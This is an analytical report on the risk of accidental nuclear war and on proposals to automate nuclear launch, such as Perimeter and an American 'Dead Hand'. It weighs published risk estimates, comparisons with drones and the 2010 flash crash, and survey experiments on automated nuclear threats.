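Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear war that starts when the United States or Russia launches after a false sign of attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. They drew on American counts of warning conferences from 1977 to 1983, assumed that the most likely rate of crises was one in 50 years, and ran the calculation 10,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of such a war each year and the median was 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of the results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

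Barrett and colleagues assumed that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If resolution takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, a share of e^(−*w*/*y*) of false alarms is still unresolved at the deadline. With an average of three minutes, for example, shortening the deadline from ten minutes to three would raise the unresolved share from 4 per cent to 37 per cent.

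The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false warning that had led a president to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For events that have never happened, they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases on record. After *n* cases without a launch, this gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in three after a single case.

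Podvig doubts even the Norwegian case. No disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that the briefcase terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to President Yeltsin the next day. Without this case, the formula gives one in two, because there is no remaining evidence of restraint.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' rule to estimate the risk from accidents and false alarms over the 44 years of the Cold War. Lundgren weighted each mishap, counting missile warnings five times as much as other mishaps during a crisis, and looked for cases in which the military had mistaken one for an attack. Lundgren counted only the September 1983 alarm, reasoning that the Soviet system had failed and Petrov had dismissed the warning contrary to procedure. Lundgren then estimated the chance that each mistake would have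 caused a war if uncorrected, at 76 per cent for the 1979 test data and 30 per cent for Petrov's alarm.

The estimated chance of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War was 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 3.5 to 78 per cent. Leaving out the Petrov incident cut the estimate to 15 per cent, so more than half of the original figure depends on how one interprets that incident.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate the risk during crises only. They concluded that if the superpowers were prepared to launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. If one such crisis occurred every 50 years, the risk would average about 1 per cent a year.

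Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes, not only mistakes, by ruling out values that seem too high or too low. A risk of 10 per cent a year is hard to reconcile with 66 years of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent a year, a nuclear war would be expected about once in 1,000 years, and Hellman finds it implausible that the world would get through some 15 crises like the one over Cuba in that time. This leaves an estimate of roughly 1 per cent a year.

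| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false sign of attack | 2% (average), 0.9% (median) | 0.02–7% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by mishap in the Cold War | About 1% | 0.08–3.5% |
| Wallace and colleagues | A false alarm that could trigger an attack in a crisis | About 1%, with one crisis in 50 years | – |
| Hellman | Nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | 0.3–3% |

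(Lundgren's yearly figures are conversions from the 44-year totals.)

The agreement around 1 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in a shared input would affect several estimates at once. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work, and their false-alarm counts and decision times partly from Wallace and colleagues. The ranges are a better guide to how much is known, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

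### Are the models too pessimistic?

Decades without a mistaken launch do not disprove these estimates, because they are weak evidence against a risk of 1 or 2 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues date the current warning procedures to about 1975. The chance of no mistaken launch between then and 2026 is 60 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and 36 per cent if it is 2 per cent. They calculated that the first 37 years without a launch ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above 8 per cent a year. Including the years since then lowers that limit to about 6 per cent.

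Hellman compares the absence of nuclear war so far to the record of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. It had made so few flights that a single crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. There had been signs of danger before the crash. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Hellman argues that near misses are similar signs of the risk of nuclear war.

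But near misses also show what prevented disaster, and the critics have a better case on that point. Podvig finds that Soviet officers knew their warning system was unreliable and expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis, so they readily dismissed strange alarms. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. If people let through 1 in 30 confirmed false warnings (3.3 per cent) instead of 9 per cent, the 30-year risk in the example falls to 2.5 per cent.

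Podvig adds that a Soviet alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order. Commanders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The simple model leaves out this wait. Podvig thinks Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false whatever he reported, which undermines the most influential input in Lundgren's estimate.

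For forces under human control in peacetime, the published averages are therefore probably too high. The evidence is less reassuring about a crisis, when officers expect an attack, or about a more reliable warning system that they have learned to trust. Podvig also concludes that nobody can eliminate the danger.

The lack of an accidental launch so far is even weaker evidence about automated launchers, because people were able to stop the false warnings that occurred. According to Soviet documents that Podvig cites, Perimeter never operated in a fully automatic mode. If human crews are much better than the survey participants and let through only 1 in 1,000 confirmed false warnings, the 30-year risk in the example is less than 0.1 per cent. Replacing those crews with an automated launcher that reacts to the same warnings would raise the risk to 53 per cent, and the increase would be smaller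 if the crews were less reliable.

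## Why the same faults are more dangerous in nuclear launch than in other weapons

Over-trust, malfunction and hacking affect every automated weapon, and armed forces accept some of that risk in air defences, ships' guns and drones. A mistaken nuclear launch would kill far more people, nobody could undo it, and the other side might retaliate within minutes.

### What one error does

An air-defence crew that misidentifies an aircraft can kill only the people on board and anyone under the wreckage. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three airmen in two aircraft, and the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 killed 290 people.

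Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles, can find, track and shoot at a target without a human order. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured nobody. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely.

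An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 mistakenly killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose that target, but an autonomous drone firing the same missile would have done about the same damage.

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and a single warhead on an American Minuteman III missile is about 20 times as powerful. An automated launcher might also fire far more than one warhead. Perimeter's command rockets broadcast launch codes to all the surviving missiles, so even its smallest mistaken launch could involve hundreds of warheads.

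| | Air-defence missile | Ship-defence gun | Armed drone | Automated nuclear launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from one error | Up to a full airliner | Usually few | Usually a few to dozens | Hundreds of thousands to many millions |
| Recall or destruction after firing | Possible for some types, within seconds | None | Often possible until the drone attacks | None on American missiles |
| Time to notice a mistake before firing | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Minutes, or up to about an hour for Perimeter |
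| Learning from use | Exercises and combat | Exercises and combat | Constant use in combat | Tests of parts and simulations only |
| Likely enemy response | Protest, claims for compensation | Usually none | Protest or limited retaliation | Possibly nuclear retaliation |

Navies accept that a ship's gun leaves its crew less time than a nuclear launcher would, because the damage from a fault is small and they can study what went wrong. Speed alone therefore does not explain why nuclear launch is more dangerous.

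Routine use exposes faults that testers miss. Horowitz and colleagues describe a 2007 software fault that made eight F-22 fighters lose their navigation and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line. The pilots got home, and engineers corrected the software. After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army changed its training so that crews now practise situations in which the system is wrong. An automated nuclear launcher would have no routine use to expose its faults, and its first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

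### Why nobody can call a ballistic missile back

A bomber crew can turn back until it releases its weapons. Drones can carry software that sends them home when they lose contact with their operators, but the software does not always work. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. This risk of losing control is one reason American generals have been reluctant to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft.

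A ballistic missile cannot turn back. Allen and Levin (2024) explain in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that the engines of a land-based missile burn for only about five minutes. The warheads then coast for another 20 to 25 minutes along a path fixed by their speed and gravity. The only way to stop them is to destroy or disarm them in flight.

It is technically possible to destroy a missile after launch, and missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile goes off course. Strategic Air Command refused to put such a device on armed missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union would learn how to trigger it and destroy them all in flight. American missiles still have no recall or self-destruct link, a choice that favors the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

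Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to add a one-way abort link to its next land-based missile, and they think modern encryption has resolved the fear of sabotage. The physicist Sherman Frankel had made a similar case decades earlier in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He calculated that a 32-digit binary code has about four billion combinations, so if a missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. Stealing the code would be a more realistic danger, and Frankel conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage.

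Frankel also saw that the target country would need to know the warhead had been stopped. The cheapest method would be a signal that disarms the warhead, but the target country's radars would still show an incoming missile, and that country might retaliate before the harmless warhead landed. An ordinary explosion might not convince the target country either, since an attacker could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore suggested setting off the warhead in space at very low power, so that satellites could detect the X-rays and confirm that it was gone.

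An abort link would help least with an automated launcher. Someone would have to notice the mistake and have both the code and a working transmitter, all within about half an hour. If a system like Perimeter fired because a fault had cut off leaders who were still alive, the same fault might stop them from sending the abort signal.

A longer flight helps leaders cancel an attack only if they can still communicate with the weapon. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland, according to Horowitz and colleagues. But radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so Russian leaders who changed their minds during that time might have no reliable way to call off the torpedo.

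### How one mistaken launch draws a deliberate one

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Iran had years to decide how to respond, and waiting did not weaken its ability to do so.

A country that sees nuclear missiles coming may think it has to respond before they land. The National Security Archive (2019) traces this thinking in the United States to the late 1950s, when the Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes. The current policy, called "launch under attack", permits the United States to fire its land-based missiles once "multiple, independent sensors" have detected an attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based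 Nuclear Missiles* (2020) argues that this policy could lead the United States to start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

A mistaken launch is more dangerous than a false alarm because the missiles are real. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people could dismiss the warnings because other evidence contradicted them. If an automated Russian system fired by mistake, American satellites would see the exhaust and radars would track the warheads. Every check would correctly confirm that missiles were coming, but no sensor could show that Russia hadn't meant to launch them.

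Russia could say the launch was an accident. A 1971 agreement requires Moscow and Washington to notify each other immediately of an accident that could start a nuclear war, and to try to destroy or disarm the weapon. But an attacker who wanted to delay retaliation would send the same message, and the American president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to believe it.

Retaliation for a mistaken launch is not certain, even between nuclear powers. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, protested but did not shoot back. Restraint was easier because there was only one missile, it was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, and it did not explode. A president might well wait to see where a single missile landed, but hundreds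 of missiles heading for American bases would look like the kind of attack that launch under attack was designed for.

Even a modest chance of retaliation would account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that a mistaken launch destroys one city and kills 300,000 people, and that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear exchange that kills another 50 million. The expected toll is 300,000 + 0.1 × 50,000,000 = 5.3 million deaths, and 94 per cent of them come from the response. (The numbers are invented.)

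American warheads exploding in Russia would also give Perimeter, if it was switched on, real explosions to detect, and by then every system on both sides could be working as designed.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems can quickly drive one another to an outcome that nobody chose, as happened in the stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the official investigation.

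Markets were already nervous about European debt when a large fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

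The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Korsmo (2014) puts the share market's loss at more than $500 billion in under five minutes, and about $1 trillion over the day up to that point.

The selling program had followed its rule, and most of the other programs had presumably followed theirs, but together they caused harm. The fund manager's sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of a similar number of contracts, using people as well as software, had taken more than five hours.

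Many firms stopped trading, which made prices fall further. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that these firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Berman, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, needed a team working for three months just to assemble the share-trading data. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy (2010), the head of the company that runs the E-Mini's exchange, told the Senate that its review had found no evidence of improper trading. The public did not learn that someone had been sending the market false signals until five years after the crash, when American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day to mislead other traders' software. Sarao later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

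The exchange's software ended the fall by automatically stopping trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within three minutes of reopening, the index contract had regained about 40 points. That evening the exchanges and a regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. Regulators then introduced a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. It halted trading about a dozen times in the next few months, so regulators could study and improve it.

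None of these remedies is available for nuclear launch. An exchange can pause trading for everyone because all the traders use its computers, but no institution controls the nuclear forces of both enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the market recovered, whereas nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

The comparison is limited because thousands of programs were trading in 2010, while Perimeter is the only known automated launcher and has never had another to interact with. Feedback is more likely between systems that raise the alert level. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to launch under attack may look much like one preparing to strike first. If software on each side raised readiness whenever the other side did, both could reach full alert without anyone deciding to. So far, people have been able to break that cycle by waiting, as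 the exchange did.

### Autonomy in drones and autonomy in nuclear launch

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) conclude that autonomy can be acceptable in drones but not in nuclear launch. They expect states to use millions of drones, too many to manage without AI. A drone that can finish its mission alone is also harder to stop by jamming its radio link and needs no control cable. They want "appropriate safeguards" but do not specify them. They argue that automated nuclear launch has "large and unique risks compared to other AI-powered weapons systems", even though it might give a state some advantage in bargaining.

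Their main reason is the difference in destructive power, though drones offset some of it because they are used far more often. Suppose a state flies a million drone missions a year and one in 1,000 wrongly kills three people, causing 3,000 deaths a year. If a mistaken launch by an automated nuclear system would kill 100 million people, it would have to happen less than once in about 33,000 years to cause fewer deaths on average. Confirming such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 100,000 years of testing without a mistaken launch, while the drones' error rate would be obvious within weeks. The drones in this invented example still do serious harm, and the strike on the school in Minab shows how much a single conventional attack can do. The difference in harm supports treating the two kinds of weapon differently, but it is not a sufficient reason to accept autonomy in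 drones.

One objection is that conventional automation can itself start a nuclear crisis, a point Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made in 2019. An autonomous weapon might hit a command post that also serves nuclear forces, or automated hacking software might accidentally enter an enemy's nuclear network. A third country could take over one side's drone and use it to widen a war. A state that expected to lose a war fought at machine speed might also put its nuclear forces on higher alert or give launch authority to field commanders.

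Recent events give this objection some support, but they also show that people can contain such a crisis. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases. These attacks were deliberate, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its leaders could see who was attacking and with what. A launcher programmed to treat the loss of a warning radar as a sign of nuclear attack would have had no information beyond the loss itself. Drones are therefore most likely to cause a nuclear war if the country they attack has automated its nuclear response. The objection justifies keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and their sensors, but it does not show that an autonomous drone is as dangerous as an automated launcher.

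A defender of automation could also reply that people make bad launch decisions. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) warns that a president could be "steamrolled" into ordering a launch, because American procedures steer the decision towards plans prepared in advance. A president who has a few minutes and a list of attack options may add little judgement. However, the Air Force requires nuclear software to make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one, according to an article from the Arms Control Association. This requirement protects against accidents and unauthorised launches, but not against a valid order based on a false warning.

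An automated launcher should therefore be compared with fallible leaders. But it does not remove their mistakes, because they can still order a launch themselves. If the leaders and the machine would each launch by mistake once in 500 years on average, the country would have a mistaken launch about once in 250 years. The machine lowers the overall rate only if having it makes the leaders less likely to launch by mistake.

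The argument for a system that only retaliates, such as Perimeter, is that it does not act on missile warnings and that leaders who trust it can wait before launching.

We can estimate roughly when this would make a country safer. In the earlier example, a force that launches on warning has a 6.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years if people let through 9 per cent of confirmed false warnings. Suppose a retaliation-only launcher would fire wrongly once in 100 years of operation.

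| Arrangement | Chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years |
|---|---|
| People launch on warning, no automated launcher | 6.5% |
| Automated launcher on for one month in total, and people never launch on warning | 0.08% |
| Automated launcher on for one month in total, and people still launch on warning | 6.6% |
| Automated launcher always on, and people never launch on warning | 26% |

The once-in-100-years figure is invented, and the true rate would probably be higher in a crisis, when leaders would be most likely to switch the system on. The table still supports the objection if leaders rarely activate the launcher and having it actually persuades them to wait. In that case, the launcher could be safer than people who launch on warning. It is uncertain whether Perimeter ever led Soviet leaders to wait, because accounts conflict on whether Soviet forces planned to launch on warning.

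Most of the improvement in that case comes from waiting, which people can do without a machine. An article in War on the Rocks argues that giving up launch under attack would let the United States replace a rushed decision with a deliberate one based on evidence of an attack. About half of the active American warheads are on submarines, which are hard to find and could retaliate hours or days later. Automation helps only if a country fears that nobody with the authority to order a launch would survive.

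## The case for automating launch, and what it assumes about failure

A state might accept the risks of over-trust, malfunction and hacking if it gained enough from an automated launcher. Defenders of automated launch say that guaranteed retaliation would deter a surprise attack. A state could also use the launcher for blackmail, because other governments may take a threat more seriously if a computer will carry it out.

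### Guaranteed retaliation

Attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is close to suicide, so an attacker needs a way to prevent retaliation. Killing the leaders before they can give an order takes far fewer warheads than destroying hundreds of missiles. If the attacker knows that retaliation will follow anyway, neither killing the leaders nor striking quickly achieves anything.

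The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States was losing this protection because its leaders had less and less time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles take about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, and a stealthy, low-flying cruise missile might evade radar. An enemy could strike first with such weapons to destroy the command network before a launch order went out.

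Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies: building forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming; and placing missiles near an enemy's borders to push it into arms control. They proposed a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous".

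*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. After the election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

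The president would now have less than ten minutes to decide, possibly while moving to a bunker, and does not take part in the regular exercises. A choice made calmly in peacetime might well be better, but manual mode offers that benefit without automating the launch. In automatic mode, the software would still have to determine whether an attack was happening, and warning systems failed at this in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

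Lowther (2019) replied in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics expected AI to be perfect, although people also make mistakes and rely on layers of protection. The 2024 proposal includes such layers. Several algorithms of different designs would analyse the same data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This would catch errors made by only one algorithm, but not errors they all shared. Referring disagreements to a person also brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove, and an intruder could cause that delay by fooling a single algorithm.

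### Do submarines already guarantee retaliation?

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) answered that the new Russian weapons changed little. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach the bomber and command bases in the middle of the country. Avangard, a rocket-launched warhead that glides and manoeuvres, is slower than an ordinary missile over long distances, so leaders would have more time.

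Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues the opposite, that gliding weapons cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them late. Both could be partly right. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider, but radar picks up the glider later than a normal warhead because it flies lower. Leaders would then get the first report on time but the confirmation late, and would be more tempted to act on one sensor's report.

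The more important reply is that the United States does not have to retaliate quickly. It always has missile submarines at sea, and Michael Horowitz says in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) that a country with secure retaliatory forces can tolerate losing some warning time. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the enemy's first strike. That is true, but launching sooner would not stop missiles already on their way. It could allow the United States to use its land-based missiles before they were destroyed, and to hit weapons the enemy had held back.

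A launcher deters by raising *p*, the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. If the attacker would gain *G* without retaliation and lose *L* with it, attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means that *p* must be below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *G*, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, so a launcher that raises *p* from 90 to 99 per cent makes no difference. A launcher adds deterrence only if the attacker would otherwise be almost certain of escaping retaliation, or expects to be attacked anyway and so has less to lose by going first.

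Submarines will probably remain hard to find. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that radar barely penetrates seawater and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at once while the other side used decoys and jamming. This applies less to Russia. The American navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for part of the Cold War because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

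The best remaining argument for an automated launcher is that nobody may be alive to give the submarines an order, but people can solve that problem without one. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and "letters of last resort". British prime ministers already write these letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

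The United States has also given commanders advance authority to retaliate. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior officers could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are much the same. The officers could still ask whether the evidence made sense, but the arrangement also gave more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

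### Perimeter as a brake on Soviet leaders

Some of Perimeter's defenders value it mainly for its effect on the leaders who control it. In a 2009 Nicholas Thompson article excerpted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Valery Yarynich and another source say the Soviet Union built Perimeter to deter its own leaders from launching too early.

This would explain why Moscow kept Perimeter secret. A launch system the enemy doesn't know about cannot deter an attack, but it can still reassure its owners. The secrecy is not conclusive evidence, because the Soviet Union also feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system.

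Lowther and McGiffin cite this benefit in support of an American version, but their system would largely lose it. In automatic mode, it would respond to incoming missiles instead of waiting for nuclear explosions. The president would not have to decide quickly, but the system would still have to act quickly, and a false warning could cause it to launch American missiles.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many attacks the system would deter. In the earlier example, an always-on launcher that reacted to confirmed warnings would fire by mistake about 25 times for every attack it could possibly prevent.

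The case is stronger in a crisis. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack in a tense month is 1 in 10 and switching the launcher on halves it, which is generous for a country with submarines at sea. That removes 5 percentage points of risk, while mistaken launches add only 0.2 points if a second source still catches 99 per cent of false warnings, but 19 points if it catches none. The defensive argument therefore assumes that the checks on warnings will keep working in a crisis, when they are most likely to fail.

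### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state that wants to seize territory has a different reason to automate, which is to make its nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would bring nuclear retaliation. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear threats work for anything except self-defence. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir in the hope that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

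The economist Thomas Schelling described a way round this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

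*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this to automated launch. Putting missiles on alert or making a public promise raises the risk of war, but someone still has to decide to fire and may lose their nerve. A computer does not fear retaliation, so it will hold back only if it has been programmed to. The paper quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

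Three survey experiments tested the idea using a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is on.

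The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the human-controlled one.

| | 800 British citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |
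| Support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant change | Down 9 points |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, against 11 per cent when it was not, but between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it in each version. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, so participants could imagine that Putin might still override it. The effect on willingness to back down was then too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the theory, because a leader who can still override the computer has not committed to carrying out the threat, but the difference between the two experiments could also be due to chance.

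The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when the threat came from a computer, which nobody can bargain with, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to one.

The result may also be due to chance. Nine points is about ten MPs, and a gap that large would appear about twice in 100 tries if automation made no difference. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one would look that strong is about 6 per cent. Each MP also saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The experiments are good evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the public, but weaker evidence that it would change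 a government's decision.

The public experiments also tested whether an automated threat would have longer-term drawbacks for Russia. Compared with a human-controlled threat, an automated one did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz shows that it did so compared with a vague threat. Most of the backlash therefore seems to come from threatening openly, whether the threat is automated or not.

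### Gaining from an unreliable machine

Citizens thought the automated system was more likely to fire by accident, even if NATO did nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this risk, normally a drawback in a weapon, may help a state making threats, since the other side may give in to escape the danger.

This works only if backing down makes NATO safer. Suppose the launcher fires with probability *c* if NATO crosses the red line and *a* if it does not. Backing down then reduces the probability of a launch by *c* − *a*. If the launcher fired at random, *c* and *a* would be equal, and NATO would gain nothing by backing down.

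In the first experiment, automation raised both perceived probabilities by about the same amount, 12 points for *c* and 13 for *a*. By the citizens' estimates, backing down protected them no better from the automated system than from Putin, but they were more willing to back down when facing the automated system. They may have expected Russia to switch the system off after winning, or they may have been more frightened. If the first explanation is right, Russia could gain most from an unreliable launcher by promising to turn it off as soon as NATO gave in.

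Russia would face the same danger, because NATO could retaliate for an accidental launch. But a state that uses a launcher for blackmail has less reason to reassure others that the launcher is safe, and might avoid publicising its safeguards. A state that wants only to deter an attack has good reason to publicise them, since an enemy that fears an accidental launch may strike first.

### Bluffing and verification

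A blackmailer would do best if everyone feared the launcher but it was not switched on. Participants in the experiments knew that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, but a real government might have only Putin's word for it. Russia would not share the software, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Even inspecting the software would not prove that the system was on.

Tests provide limited proof. Blair describes a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984 in which a command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both rockets, launched 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable at the time. Announcing the test beforehand would have made its purpose clear, but would not have shown whether the system would be on in a crisis.

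Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader's claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable if the leader made it publicly, was losing a war or was known to distrust the army. They also argue that a reasonable chance that the claim is true may be enough to make another government hesitate. Bluffing avoids the risk of malfunction, but governments that come to expect bluffs may ignore a warning about a launcher that really is on.

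North Korea made a related threat in a 2022 law, under which a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch the weapons, and outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

### Would autocracies be more tempted?

James Johnson, a specialist on AI and nuclear strategy, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that authoritarian governments have stronger reasons to automate launch. The United States gave generals the authority to launch on their own, but a ruler who fears a coup may not want to do so. Automation would keep control within a small circle of trusted officials. The temptation to automate is greater if the country's weapons might not survive a first strike.

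Singer takes the opposite view, that autocrats are the least likely leaders to hand such a decision to anyone or anything else. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about China's general priorities, but a secret nuclear project would probably not appear in published requests.

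Singer's argument is convincing for a system that could overrule a living leader, but weaker for one that acts only after the leader's death, because such a system takes power from the generals who would otherwise inherit it. The only state known to have built one, the Soviet Union, was an autocracy, but it normally kept its system, Perimeter, switched off and reportedly rejected a fully automatic version.

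## Which safeguards address which failure

Even a state that never automates the launch decision relies on computers to warn of an attack, so it needs protection against over-trust, malfunction and hacking. Nuclear forces have many safeguards, but these were designed mainly to prevent unauthorised launches and contain equipment failures. They are less effective against a valid order that leaders give because of a false warning.

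| Safeguard | Over-trust | Malfunction | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Helps only if the two people use separate information | Stops a stray signal from completing a launch alone | Stops a lone insider |
| Code locks | No effect | Stop a faulty circuit from arming a weapon | Stop forged orders, unless the intruder has the codes |
| Separate, diverse software | May increase it | Catches errors in a single version | Forces an intruder to defeat several programs |
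| Lower alert levels | Give people time to check | Give time to identify false warnings | Give time to find an intruder |
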